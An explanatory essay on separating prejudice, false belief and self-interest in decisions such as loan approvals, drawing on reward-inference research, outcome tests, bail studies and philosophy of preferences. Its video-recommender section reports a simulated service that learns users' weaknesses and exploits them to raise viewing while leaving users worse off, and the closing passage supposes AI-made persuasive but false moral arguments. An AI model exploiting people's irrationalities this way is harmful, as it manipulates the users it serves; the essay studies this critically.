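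One program that assumed perfect planning scored 87% when the assumption was true but only 9% when the agent was merely noisy. The two successful attempts to learn the planner did better on average than either fixed assumption, but one was given tasks with known rewards and the other started by assuming that the agent was close to perfect.

Without such help, the program learned almost nothing about the rewards, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Yet it predicted the agents' actions in new grids better than any other program. For the perfect agent, it predicted 72% of actions correctly, compared with 64% for the program that started from a perfect planner. Someone who judged the programs by their predictions, as the builders of GRADE and the St George's program did, would have chosen this one despite its failure to learn the rewards.

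Shah and colleagues were less enthusiastic about learning the planner than you might expect from the averages, because they had to represent it with a neural network, which plans only approximately. With an exact planner and a perfect agent, the score rose to 98%. They concluded that the approximation hurts performance more than learning helps. Their detailed figures support this only for the agents without noise. An exact planner that assumed a perfect agent beat the program that learned from known rewards on all six of these agents, but lost on five of the six noisy ones, twice scoring only 9%.

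The test was also easier than learning from a loan officer would be. Shah and colleagues suggest that the biased agents often reached the best square eventually, so a program could find the goal from where they ended up. The loan officer's decisions have no such end point. The method also assumes that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, which could cause serious errors here. From the decisions about group A, the program would learn that the officer judges risk accurately and pursues profit. If it applied that model of the officer's planning to group B, only the officer's goals could explain the 0.90. The program would then mistake the officer's false belief about group B for a wish to avoid lending to them.

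Hong, Bhatia and Dragan have since proved that a slightly wrong model of human error can, in the worst case, cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred rewards. Under some further assumptions, however, the error in the rewards grows only in proportion to the error in the model.

### How people read each other's motives

Even so, people routinely work out each other's motives. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Russell describes seeing someone walk up to a cash machine, press some buttons and take the money. We immediately see a person getting cash, rather than seeing moving arms and legs and then calculating a purpose. We can be wrong, since the person might be using a secret code to steal from the machine, or acting in a film. But if we notice a camera crew, we quickly correct ourselves.

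Armstrong and Mindermann agree that people judge one another's values from behaviour and that these judgments often match. But their theorem applies to human observers too, so people must be using something besides the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People did not learn these by observation alone, and a machine would need them too.

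Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give some examples of assumptions about what people feel and value. One is that a person who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. Most people would never think to write that down. Others are that moral values matter more than tastes, and that a person would want to be rid of unconscious prejudices. Under this last assumption, a machine would disregard an unconscious dislike of group B, but someone would have to decide that the assumption applies to the officer, who might not agree.

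This seems to be the right answer to the objection, but people can share a mistaken assumption about someone's motives, and their agreement will then look like insight. For example, the legal staff in North Carolina who worked with judges did not mention grooming when researchers asked them what influences detention decisions. A cash machine is also an unusually easy case because it has one main purpose. A refused loan could serve any of the purposes in the table of four readings, and colleagues who share the officer's view of group B may find the most flattering one obvious.

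Most current methods assume that people are rational apart from random noise. That assumption is too strong, and a preference for simplicity is too weak. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few modest assumptions between these two would make it possible to learn values, given enough data. Gorman and Armstrong expect programmers to find such assumptions by trial and error, because a complete list would be far too complex to write by hand.

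### The danger of knowing people's weaknesses

A machine that can separate people's values from their errors knows what their errors are, and could exploit them. Gorman and Armstrong studied this with a simulated service that recommends one video a day, chosen from 1,000. Each video has five features that relate to what the user enjoys, such as genre, and five that relate to the user's weaknesses, such as cliffhangers. Write D for the squared distance between the video and the user's preferences, and W for the squared distance between the video's tricks and the user's weaknesses. The chance that the user watches to the end is

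e^(−D − W),

and the value of the video to the user, compared with doing something else, is 10 − 100D. Tricks therefore make people watch without making the video any better for them.

A user has a 64% chance of finishing a video with D = 0.05 and W = 0.40, and gains 5 points from watching it. The user has an 82% chance of finishing another video with D = 0.20 and W = 0, but loses 10 points from watching it. A service designed to get people to finish videos will recommend the second.

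Across 150 simulated users, a service that had information on both their preferences and their weaknesses got them to finish 77% of its videos on average, and left them about 2.4 points worse off per video than if they had done something else. A service that always chose the video the user would most enjoy got them to finish 46%, but users gained about 3 points. Services that started with only the preferences or only the weaknesses were equally good at getting users to watch. The one that started with the preferences did less harm at first, but became worse for users as it learned their weaknesses.

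Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is more dangerous for an AI to know people's irrationalities than their values. Their simulation illustrates this conclusion more than it tests it, because they decided in advance that tricks have no value to the user and that the service's only goal is finished videos. A service whose goal was the user's enjoyment could use the same knowledge to avoid the tricks.

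Gorman and Armstrong recommend that machines learn values directly, instead of learning people's biases first and then deducing values from behaviour. That would be safer, but it is hard to see how to do it with a record of decisions. They accept that behaviour does not reveal values without extra assumptions, and that people often don't say what they really want. To discount a loan officer's fear of being blamed for bad loans to group B, a machine has to model that fear. The company that sold the machine could then use this model to make the machine's recommendations harder to reject, for example by warning the officer that managers will review every loan approved against the machine's advice.

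## What further evidence can separate prejudice, error and interest

The loan officer's 0.90 threshold for group B could come from dislike, a false belief, unpaid paperwork or a real cost to the lender. All four predict the same decisions, so telling them apart requires evidence beyond the list of approvals and refusals. Researchers have several ways of getting that evidence, each of which works only if certain assumptions hold.

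### What borderline cases reveal

Some decisions reveal much more about the decision-maker than others do. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, compare an official's decisions about two travellers during an outbreak of a dangerous disease. One has a test result that rules out the disease with certainty. Nobody would quarantine this traveller, so letting them go reveals nothing about the official. The other has some symptoms and no test. An official who cares most about public health might quarantine this traveller, while one who cares most about freedom of movement might not.

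Laidlaw and Russell (the same Stuart Russell who discussed the passport official) study such choices under the name of inverse decision theory. The decision-maker has to answer yes or no without knowing which answer is right, and can make two kinds of mistake. A wrong yes costs c and a wrong no costs 1 − c. Only the ratio of the two costs affects the decision, so one can always scale them to add up to 1. If q is the probability that yes is right, the expected costs are

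yes: c × (1 − q)

no: (1 − c) × q.

Yes is at least as good as no when c(1 − q) ≤ (1 − c)q, which simplifies to q ≥ c. The decision threshold is therefore c, the relative cost of a wrong yes. For the lender, a bad loan costs 1 and refusing a good one forgoes 0.25, so c is 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.80.

To estimate c, the analyst sorts the cases by q and looks for the point where the answers switch from no to yes. Laidlaw and Russell prove that the estimate will be within ε of the truth, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of decisions m satisfies

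m ≥ log(2/δ) / (p_c × ε).

Here p_c measures how common borderline cases are. If applicants' chances of repaying range evenly from 0.5 to 1, then p_c is 2, and 4% of applicants fall within 0.02 above the threshold and another 4% within 0.02 below it. The estimate is close enough once the record contains at least one applicant from each of these strips. For ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 3.69/0.04, which rounds up to 93 decisions. (The chance that 93 random applicants all miss one particular strip is 0.96⁹³, or about 2.2%, so the chance of missing either is below 5%.)

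If borderline cases were a tenth as common, the analyst would need 923 decisions. If every case were obvious, so that q was always 0 or 1, no number of decisions would be enough. Laidlaw and Russell also prove that no other method would need far fewer decisions.

The analyst can estimate c separately for each group. With only 93 decisions about each group, the method recovers the officer's values of 0.80 for A and 0.90 for B, each to within 0.02. Estimating c also avoids a mistake that can come from comparing the groups' average repayment rates. Suppose a different officer requires a 0.80 chance of repayment from everybody, but most of A's borrowers have a 0.98 chance of repaying and most of B's have a 0.82 chance. B's borrowers will default more often, so the officer will appear to have been lenient with B despite applying the same standard to both groups.

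### What the analyst has to know already

The calculation requires the true q for every applicant, including those the officer refused, for whom the lender has no repayment data. Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge that analysts rarely know these probabilities, and leave estimating them to other statistical methods.

They also assume that the decision-maker knows the same probabilities, which excludes false beliefs. If the officer wants exactly what the lender wants but thinks that B's applicants are 10 points less likely to repay than they are, the method will still report a c of 0.90 for group B. It will have found the officer's threshold correctly but misclassified a factual mistake as a preference.

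The method can handle some other mistakes. Laidlaw and Russell allow for people who ignore part of the evidence, such as a doctor in a busy emergency room who looks only at blood pressure and heart rate. A loan officer might similarly look at income and ignore savings. At one income level, half the applicants have savings and a 0.95 chance of repaying, and half have no savings and a 0.75 chance. The officer estimates the average, 0.85, for all of them and approves them all. At a lower income level, the chances are 0.88 and 0.64, so the officer estimates 0.76 and refuses them all. An analyst who assumes that the officer read the whole file will find approvals at 0.75 and refusals at 0.88, which no single threshold can explain. An analyst who knows that the officer ignores savings will use 0.85 and 0.76 instead, which fit a threshold of 0.80.

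The formula for m stays the same when the analyst knows which evidence the officer ignores. If the analyst has only a list of possibilities, halving the margin of error can take about four times as many decisions instead of twice as many. The proof for this case also requires the list to meet a technical condition, and Laidlaw and Russell give an example where the condition fails and no amount of data reveals c.

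If the analyst makes only the vaguer assumption that the officer's decisions are nearly optimal, even unlimited data will not determine c. This agrees with Armstrong and Mindermann's result.

### Lending to the same people again

A lender's false belief that a borrower will not repay should weaken as the borrower repays, but a dislike of the borrower may not. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–Algorithmic Bias*, used this difference to separate belief-based from preference-based bias at an Asian company that makes small loans online. They found both kinds of bias, and both favoured women. The belief-based bias diminished as evaluators saw how borrowers repaid.

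The detailed figures below come from an earlier version, *Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias* (2021), and are preliminary. Loans averaged about $450 and ran for one to eight months. Between January 2015 and September 2017, the company received 311,200 applications from 139,454 people and approved 44% of them. Its staff made every decision without software, and the company assigned applicants to them at random. About 53,500 people applied more than once, which gave the researchers a sequence of decisions about each of them.

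In their model, an evaluator first estimates the applicant's chance of repaying, p, from details such as income, education and sex. If the applicant has borrowed before, the evaluator also considers how late the last loan was, whether the borrower had a positive attitude when the company got in touch, and whether family or friends helped to pay. The evaluator then approves if

z × [p × gain − (1 − p) × loss] − k + chance

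is above zero. The number z says how much the evaluator cares about profit. The charge k applies only to men and represents dislike, much like the fixed charge of 0.125 in the loan officer's case. A biased belief enters through p instead, and new information can correct it.

Hu and colleagues estimated k at 0.24, clearly above zero. The belief was modest. An evaluator who would give a new female applicant an 80% chance of repaying would give an otherwise identical man about 78%.

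To measure the effects of these biases, Hu and colleagues needed to know whether rejected applicants would have repaid. The company had run an experiment in which it approved everyone who applied during one month. They used that month's data to simulate evaluators without one or both biases. They also trained models to predict default, using the loans that each kind of evaluator would have approved as training data. The gaps in the table are differences in approval rates between women and men who would have repaid.

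| Bias removed from the evaluators | Change in the company's profit | Gap in the evaluators' decisions | Gap in the decisions of a model trained on their loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.7 points | 7.5 points |
| Dislike of men | +2.6% | 6.9 points | 6.2 points |
| Belief about men | +3.9% | 5.1 points | 7.4 points |
| Both | +6.1% | 2.5 points | 5.6 points |

In the published version, Hu and colleagues attribute the extra profit mainly to approving more men, especially men who would repay. This is some evidence that the evaluators' belief was exaggerated, since ignoring an accurate belief should normally reduce profit. But men made up more than four-fifths of applicants. If the evaluators were too cautious about everybody, almost any change that led them to approve more men would have raised profit, even if their belief about how men compared with women was accurate.

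The models were outcome models, but they inherited part of the bias through selective labels. Removing both biases reduced the evaluators' gap by 7.2 points but the models' gap by only 1.9. By this measure, the models kept about a quarter of the effect of the human biases. The remaining 5.6 points must have had other causes, such as differences between men's and women's files. This test also could not have produced the bias reversal that Rambachan and Roth describe. That reversal requires evaluators to know something useful that is not in the file, and the simulated approvals depended only on recorded information and chance.

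Removing the belief narrowed the evaluators' gap by 6.8 points among new applicants. Among repeat applicants it changed the gap by only 1.0 point, as one would expect if repayment corrects beliefs. Removing dislike narrowed the gap by 3.7 points for new applicants and 1.3 for repeat ones. That decline is harder to explain by learning, because the model holds dislike constant. Part of it probably comes from who applies again, since the company barred defaulters, and the men and women who came back repaid more similarly to each other than first-time applicants did.

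When the simulation removed both biases, the evaluators had a smaller gap than the model for new applicants (2.0 points against 4.0) but a larger one for repeat applicants (2.7 against 1.9). Hu and colleagues therefore suggest that people whose bias has been reduced should assess new applicants, and a model should assess repeat applicants. The study does not test whether any training could produce unbiased evaluators.

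### When a belief doesn't fade

Hu and colleagues can separate the two biases only by assuming how each behaves over time. Their model counts anything in how evaluators treat men that repayment doesn't change as dislike, k. If evaluators found men more troublesome to chase for late payments, k would include this private interest. It would also include a false belief that an evaluator refused to revise.

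People do not always revise their beliefs as a statistician would. Hu and colleagues first tried a model in which evaluators gradually combined old and new evidence, but it fitted badly. In the version that fitted best, the borrower's attitude on the last loan received 98% of the weight and the number of days overdue only 1%. The first impression then counted for almost nothing. An evaluator with such a short memory would lose a false belief quickly, but a single rude phone call could also create a new one.

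Experience with many borrowers might have a similar effect to experience with one. Brock and a colleague showed loan officers in Turkey real applications with the applicant's sex assigned at random. The officers approved men and women equally often, but were 26% more likely to ask for a guarantor when the same application appeared to come from a woman. A study of approvals alone would have missed this difference, which was concentrated among officers who were young, inexperienced or biased about gender.

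The officers saw a randomly assigned sex for each applicant, so the experiment shows that the applicant's sex caused the difference, but it provides less evidence about why. A link with inexperience suggests a mistaken belief that officers later correct. However, experienced officers may instead have learned to hide a dislike of lending to women, or officers with that dislike may have left the job.

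### Judging decisions by the people who only just got a yes

An outcome test, an idea that goes back to the economist Gary Becker, compares the marginal cases from each group to detect a double standard. Dobbie and colleagues used this test at the British lender. The loan officer's weakest borrowers would repay 80% of the time in group A and 90% of the time in group B, which shows that the officer holds group B to a higher standard.

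The difficulty is finding the weakest people who were accepted, because a file doesn't say how close the decision was. Random assignment of cases to judges solves this in principle. Suppose that, out of every 100 defendants from group A, a strict judge releases 80, of whom 12 miss their court date, and a lenient judge releases 90, of whom 17 do. The lenient judge's ten extra defendants account for five extra failures, so the failure rate at the margin is

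(17 − 12) / (90 − 80) = 50%.

For group B, suppose the strict judge releases 70 defendants with 10 failures and the lenient judge releases 80 with 13. The 10 additional releases add 3 failures, so the marginal rate is 30%. These judges release group A defendants at a risk of up to 50%, but group B defendants only up to 30%.

David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang applied this reasoning to bail judges in Miami and Philadelphia in *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* (2018). They found that marginal white defendants were roughly 20 percentage points more likely to be rearrested than marginal black defendants, so judges were holding black defendants to a stricter standard. The bias was larger among inexperienced and part-time judges, which Arnold, Dobbie and Yang took as evidence, though only suggestive, that the judges exaggerated the danger of releasing black defendants.

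The subtraction works only if the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge releases, plus others. But real judges may differ in skill as well as strictness. If the lenient judge is worse at recognising risk and the 90 releases from group A include 19 failures instead of 17, the formula gives a marginal rate of 70%. Some of those failures come from defendants the strict judge detained and the lenient judge released in place of safer people, so the figure no longer describes either judge's threshold.

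Ivan Canay, Magne Mogstad and Jack Mountjoy raised a more basic objection in *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making*. An unbiased judge need not have the same failure rate at the margin for both groups if the judge also cares about something that the researcher can't see. Take a judge who releases defendants with children up to a risk of 50%, and defendants without children up to 30%, whatever group they come from. If three-quarters of the marginal defendants in A have children but only a quarter of those in B do, the marginal failure rates are

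A: 0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 30% = 45%

B: 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 30% = 35%.

The test would show a bias of 10 points against B, although the judge applied the same rule to both groups. If the proportions were reversed, the same mechanism could hide a real bias. Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy show that the test is valid if the outcome is the only hidden consideration that drives the decision. A researcher has to justify that assumption from detailed knowledge of the institution. They argue that this casts doubt on the conclusions about bail judges.

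Where the law allows only one consideration, a judge who considers children breaks the rule, but calling that judge prejudiced would still be wrong. Even a perfect outcome test could not distinguish an officer who dislikes group B from one who underestimates it.

### A test for mistaken predictions

Ashesh Rambachan's test, which he used on New York City's bail judges, looks specifically for error. Mistakes are hard to identify because researchers know neither the decision-maker's preferences nor all the information the decision-maker had (Rambachan 2022, *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*). The published version (2024) sets out conditions under which researchers can still identify mistakes in hiring, medical diagnosis and pretrial release.

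Suppose the judge has no reason to value two kinds of defendant differently. If the judge's beliefs are accurate, the judge releases people of either kind only when their risk of missing court is below a threshold, and detains them only when it is above that same threshold. Suppose 35% of the people the judge releases from the first kind miss their court date. The threshold must then be at least 35%. Suppose we can also infer from other judges' cases that at most 20% of the people this judge detains from the second kind would have missed theirs. The threshold must then be at most 20%, so no threshold satisfies both conditions.

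Private information might explain why the judge released one defendant and not another, but it cannot account for the decisions as a whole. An average risk of 35% among the people released means that some of them were at least that risky, given everything the judge knew. A strong dislike of detaining people cannot account for the decisions either, because no risk threshold is consistent with them. This is stronger than showing that an algorithm would have made different choices.

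The test depends, though, on which features of a case the analyst allows to affect the judge's preferences. Suppose an analyst knows from other officers' loans that B applicants with a certain file repay 88% of the time. The loan officer refuses them but approves A applicants whose file implies a repayment rate of 82%. If the analyst assumes that the officer's preferences do not depend on group membership, these decisions are inconsistent and the officer must be making mistakes. If the analyst allows the officer to have different preferences for the two groups, the officer passes the test with thresholds of 80% for A and 90% for B. The officer's false belief about B then goes undetected, because it lowers every estimate for B by the same amount and so cannot be distinguished from a higher standard.

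The test is better at finding errors within a group. If the officer overreacted to one missed phone bill, he might refuse B applicants with a 0.95 chance of repaying while approving other B applicants with a 0.91 chance. Even a separate threshold for B would not explain those decisions.

### Learning from people whose goals are known

A machine could also learn to interpret behaviour from examples labelled with the agent's goals. Shah and colleagues used such examples to learn how an agent plans, then worked backwards from its behaviour to its goals. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of examples to train a neural network to infer rewards from behaviour without first learning how the agent plans.

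They tested this with a simulated robot arm. The program saw 1,280 training tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 examples of how much reward a situation was worth. In one test, the task was to pick up an object and carry it to a destination, but the demonstrating arm only reached towards the destination and never picked anything up. A robot trained on the inferred rewards closed 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for a robot trained on the true rewards. Programs that imitated the demonstrations, or assumed they were roughly optimal, got no closer to the goal.

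The program also handled arms that consistently went to the wrong place. In the extreme case, the arm went to the mirror image of its goal, much like Armstrong and Mindermann's person who wants one thing and always does the opposite. A program trained on many such arms, along with their true goals, can learn to reverse the observed behavior. On Shah and colleagues' grids, the new method recovered nearly all the available reward for each of the 12 agents.

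Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a sufficiently flexible network, their method approaches the best possible inference from observed behaviour. The main condition is that the people observed later behave like those in the training examples. The method failed when those examples left out situations that the robot could reach, sometimes inferring rewards that the robot could collect without achieving the goal.

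Even the best possible inference cannot separate explanations that produce identical behaviour. Suppose the training examples include many officers with thresholds of 0.80 and 0.90, half of whom dislike group B and half of whom have a false belief about it. The dislike is worth a charge of 0.125 per loan and the false belief a charge of zero, so the program will learn the average, 0.0625. A machine acting on that reward would require

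(1 + 0.0625) / 1.25 = 0.85

from group B, which is what neither kind of officer wants.

It is also unclear where the labels would come from. In the simulations, the researchers set the goals themselves, and they describe estimating unknown rewards as an important open problem. A lender could collect more realistic labelled decisions by paying volunteers to judge old applications under a known bonus scheme. This might teach a program how people pursue a bonus when they are tired or misinformed. But the lender cannot make volunteers sincerely dislike group B, and people paid to pretend they do may not behave like people who really do.

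### Changing one condition at a time

A lender that controls the officer's working conditions can learn more by changing them than by studying old decisions. The table gives the threshold that the officer would apply to group B after each change, for each possible reason for the original threshold of 0.90. It assumes that the officer has only one of the four reasons and responds consistently.

| What the lender changes | Dislike | False belief | Unpaid paperwork | Real extra cost to the lender |
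|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Shows the officer reliable repayment histories | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Adds a commission that makes up for the paperwork | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Doubles the officer's share of the lender's profit | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Hides which group applicants belong to | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Repayment histories remove the false belief, and the commission removes the private interest. If the same pattern of decisions remains after both changes, the cause could be dislike or a real extra cost, and the lender would have to check its accounts to tell them apart.

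A general bonus is less informative. If the officer used to give up 0.125 of the lender's profit to avoid a loan to group B, doubling the officer's share of that profit makes avoiding the loan twice as expensive for the officer. The officer will then give up only 0.0625, and the threshold falls to 0.85 whether the motive was dislike or paperwork. The fall therefore doesn't prove that the officer was unprejudiced, because acting on prejudice may have become too expensive.

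Hiding each applicant's group from the officer removes the double standard without revealing its cause. If half of the applicants are from B and the file contains no proxies, the officer must give each one a 50% chance of being from B. All four reasons then lead to a threshold of 0.85 for everybody, and some applicants from A who would previously have received loans will be refused.

Real officers may have several reasons at once. If repayment histories lowered the threshold from 0.90 to 0.86, the lender could attribute 4 points to a false belief, leaving 6 unexplained. The 4 points are a minimum estimate of the belief's effect, because an officer may distrust the new figures or take months to absorb them. An officer who knows about the experiment may also behave better until it ends.

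None of these changes shows which threshold the lender ought to use. Laidlaw and Russell suggest comparing the c inferred from doctors' decisions with medical guidelines, which requires someone to have written the guidelines. The lender's break-even point is 0.80 under the original terms, but the commission changes those terms. If it costs the lender 0.05 per loan to group B, the break-even point for that group rises to 1.05/1.25, or 0.84. The hour of paperwork was a matter of private interest when the burden fell on the officer. It is now a business expense, and group B's applicants still face a higher threshold.

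Counting the borrowers' interests changes the answer again. Suppose a repaid loan is worth 0.75 to the borrower and a default costs the borrower 0.25, in addition to the lender's own gains and losses. Leaving out the commission, the total benefit is positive when

(0.25 + 0.75)q > (1 + 0.25)(1 − q),

or when q is above about 0.56. If a repaid loan is worth only 0.15 to the borrower and a default costs the borrower 1, the threshold is about 0.83. The officer would respond to the repayment histories and the commission in exactly the same way in both cases.

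## Which of a decision-maker's motives should count

Suppose the lender has learned from its experiments why each of its loan officers requires a 0.90 chance of repayment from group B. One has a false belief, one wants to avoid unpaid paperwork, and one dislikes the group but is ashamed of his dislike. A fourth is a sincere bigot. He has studied the repayment figures and accepts them, has thought hard about his attitude, and still believes that people from B should find it harder to borrow. The lender, or a machine working for it, must then decide which of these motives to act on.

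### Leaving some preferences out

Utilitarians who judge a decision by how well it satisfies everybody's preferences met this problem long before computer scientists did. If every preference counts, bigotry counts too. In the earlier example, which counted a borrower's gain of 0.75 or loss of 0.25 along with the lender's, a loan did more good than harm when the chance of repayment, q, was above 0.56. Now suppose that 100 neighbours dislike seeing people from B get credit, and each would pay 0.01 to prevent a loan. Their objections add up to 1, so the condition becomes

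(0.25 + 0.75)q − (1 + 0.25)(1 − q) − 1 ≥ 0,

which holds only when q is 1. Nobody from B could borrow unless repayment was certain.

In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, the economist John Harsanyi removes such preferences in two steps. He first replaces people's manifest preferences, the ones their behaviour shows, with their "true" preferences, the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a fit state to choose. This step deals with the false belief, since an officer who knew the repayment figures would lend to B at 0.80. Harsanyi then excludes sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even if they survive the first step. He argues that we are obliged to help satisfy other people's preferences only because we feel goodwill towards them, and goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help him hurt another.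 The bigot still belongs to the moral community, but his hostile preferences don't count.

The paperwork is different, because wanting to avoid an hour of unpaid work isn't malicious. If that hour is a loss equivalent to 0.125 for the officer, it belongs in the sum and raises the threshold from 0.56 to 0.61. A private interest can therefore count when the aim is everyone's welfare, but it counts for much less than it did in the officer's own decisions, where the officer gave no weight to what the applicant stood to lose.

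It is harder to say where malice begins. An officer who feels uneasy around people from B and would rather avoid them may not wish them any harm. A sincere bigot may even believe that credit is bad for them. In a footnote, Harsanyi mentions an earlier philosopher's proposal to respect only legitimate interests, regrets that it lacked a clear criterion for legitimacy, and leaves the problem for another occasion.

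In a 1976 essay for The New York Review of Books, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed a test based on whom a preference concerns, not how nasty it is. He distinguished personal preferences, which concern the goods and opportunities a person enjoys, from external preferences, which concern what other people should get. The neighbours' objections are external. If officials count them, an applicant's chances depend on what other people think of him. Kind external preferences also distort the sum. If people who never swim support a new pool because they admire athletes, the swimmers' wishes in effect count twice.

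In 1945, the University of Texas law school refused a black applicant named Sweatt because state law reserved the school for whites. Dworkin imagines a law school admissions committee that has no prejudice of its own but excludes black applicants because alumni would otherwise stop giving money or because law firms could not afford to hire black lawyers. The losses might be real, but Dworkin rejects this argument for excluding black applicants because the losses arise only from other people's contempt.

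This affects the one explanation of the 0.90 that seemed legitimate, that loans to B cost the lender more. The extra 0.125 could be an ordinary expense, such as the time spent on longer forms, or it could arise because customers from A leave any branch that serves B. The lender's accounts would show the same figure in either case, but Dworkin would not allow the second as a reason.

Dworkin's distinction between personal and external preferences is harder to apply to the officer who dislikes dealing with people from B. That preference looks personal because it concerns the officer's own working day. Dworkin discusses a similar case, a white student who wants white classmates, and calls the preference parasitic on external ones because it often comes from contempt for black people. He thinks no practical test could separate the personal and external parts where prejudice is common. That is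 a good reason to distrust any argument that relies on such preferences, but it also means we often cannot use his distinction to sort one person's motives.

A reader objected that charity also depends on external preferences. Dworkin answered in The New York Review of Books a few months later that there is nothing wrong with having such preferences. An official can defend a welfare scheme by arguing that it is fair, but not by arguing that a majority likes fairness. The sincere bigot could likewise present his view as a principle about who deserves credit. Dworkin would then have to argue that the principle is wrong, as he says of caste systems. That seems right to me in substance, but it relies on a moral argument about the bigot's values rather than a neutral rule about which kinds of preference to count.

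Goodin (2010), in *Laundering preferences*, looks for ways to justify discounting a person's preference on grounds that person already accepts. The officer who is ashamed of his dislike would rather not have it, so ignoring it respects what he wants. The officer with the false belief wants profit, and his refusals don't reflect that. People may also agree to stop interfering in one another's lives if everyone else does the same. Goodin would apply these filters before weighing preferences, instead of only blocking bad results afterwards. An authority that weighs the bigot's wishes before overruling him has already insulted the applicants by treating those wishes as worth considering.

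Public discussion does some of this laundering without official help. Goodin cites anthropologists who found that Thai villagers voted on public works differently from how they had said they would, because they gave the community's needs more weight during the meeting. A loan officer who had to explain every refusal to a committee might drop his dislike of an applicant for the same reason, or he might keep it and describe it more tactfully.

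Most of these filters would not exclude a sincere bigot. He has no regrets, he will defend his view in front of any committee, and he does not need B's forbearance if his group is large and secure. Goodin accepts that the filters would miss "principled malevolence" and leaves it to policy-makers, whom voters can hold to account later. But accountability to voters may not solve the problem, since the judges who became harsher before elections were also answering to voters.

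### What the officer would want on reflection

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, proposed something similar to Harsanyi's first step but more ambitious. He proposed that a very powerful AI should aim at humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, which *Position* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) describes as what humanity would collectively want if it were more rational, knowledgeable and united. In Yudkowsky's simplest example, a man asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. In the extrapolated sense, he wants box B. By the same reasoning, the officer with the false belief wants a threshold of 0.80. Yudkowsky also asks what we would want if we were more like the people we wish we were, which covers the case of the officer who is ashamed.

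The proposal offers some protection against the sincere bigot, because the AI is supposed to act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree, and applicants from B would presumably never agree to a higher hurdle. But the bigot would not agree to remove an existing hurdle, so an AI that waited for agreement might leave it in place.

Reflection can also make a prejudice stronger. A person who dislikes group B and believes in equality can resolve the conflict by giving up either the dislike or the belief, and more knowledge does not reliably favour equality. For example, a bigot who is told that B's borrowers repay better than A's can reasonably answer, if he knows about selective labels, that they do so only because loan officers accepted the best of B's applicants. A bigot who didn't know about selective labels might have found the figures more persuasive.

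Shame is an unreliable guide too. The officer's shame clearly seems like it should override his dislike, but someone from a strict religious community may be just as ashamed of loving a person of the same sex. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes preferences as layered and notes that it is unclear which layer should have authority. Calling one layer "reflective" does not settle this, because people also learn what to be ashamed of from those around them.

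Kazeev and Phan object that extrapolated volition still makes what people want the test of what is right. They cite a UNICEF estimate that about 30% of adults worldwide think a child needs physical punishment to grow up properly. That estimate reflects what people want now, so it is weak evidence about what they would want if they knew more. Kazeev and Phan would instead train AI for competence, within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Accuracy would remove the false belief about B. But the sincere bigot has his facts right and is honest about his views, so only lawfulness could stop him.

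### Seeing a prejudice in a copy

People might be more willing to disown a prejudice if they could see their decisions from the outside. Begüm Çeliktutan, Romain Cadario and Carey Morewedge tested this in *People see more of their biases in algorithms* (2024). *Can the bias in algorithms help us see our own?* (Callahan, 2024) describes their nine experiments, which had more than 6,000 participants.

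In the first, participants saw Airbnb listings with a star rating and a host's name that sounded either white or African American, and rated how likely they were to rent each one. They then read about research on how a host's race might bias such ratings. Finally, they looked at a set of ratings and judged, on a scale from 1 to 7, how likely it was that bias had influenced them. Some saw their own ratings, labelled as their own. Others saw their own ratings labelled as an algorithm's or another person's, and some saw the output of a real algorithm based on their preferences.

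Participants saw more bias when they thought an algorithm had produced the ratings, even when the ratings were their own. They saw about as much bias in an algorithm's ratings as in another person's, so the effect has more to do with how people judge themselves than with machines. Morewedge suggests that people who look back on their own thinking may not remember thinking about race, but they can judge anyone else only by the results. The pattern also appeared for sex, age and attractiveness, and with Lyft drivers as well as Airbnb hosts.

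According to Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows*, the effect persisted when participants could earn a cash bonus for matching the judgment of someone else who had seen the same decisions, and it also appeared among participants in the disadvantaged group. In the last experiment, participants could change the ratings, and they were more likely to correct an algorithm's ratings than their own. The corrections reduced the actual bias.

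These results give the reflective view some support, since many people object to prejudice in their own decisions when they don't recognise the decisions as theirs. A lender could train a copying model on an officer's decisions and show him how it treats an A and a B applicant who both have a 0.85 chance of repaying. But someone who changes a rating they attribute to a machine may still hold the preference behind it. The participants had also just read that race could bias ratings, which hinted at what to look for, and nobody was going to stay in the listed homes. Morewedge himself says the work is at an early stage, according to Advanced Science News' *How the bias in algorithms can help us spot our own*.

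The method probably works worst on the people who need it most. In *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an experiment on hiring software, participants with more positive attitudes towards the people they were judging seemed more likely to notice the software's bias and reduce it. A sincere bigot shown a copy of his decisions may approve of them. People who notice bias when a researcher asks about it may still be influenced by it in ordinary use. Glickman and Sharot's participants thought an accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, although the two effects were equally large.

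### Values under unfamiliar conditions

Reflection could go wrong even for people with no prejudice. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, argued in 2018 that human values may have the same weakness as machine-learning models. An image classifier can work well on ordinary photographs but fail on unusual ones or ones designed to fool it. Dai suggested that a well-meaning AI could cause similar failures in people. It might give them power faster than their moral thinking could adapt, invent temptations stronger than any existing video game, or produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive.

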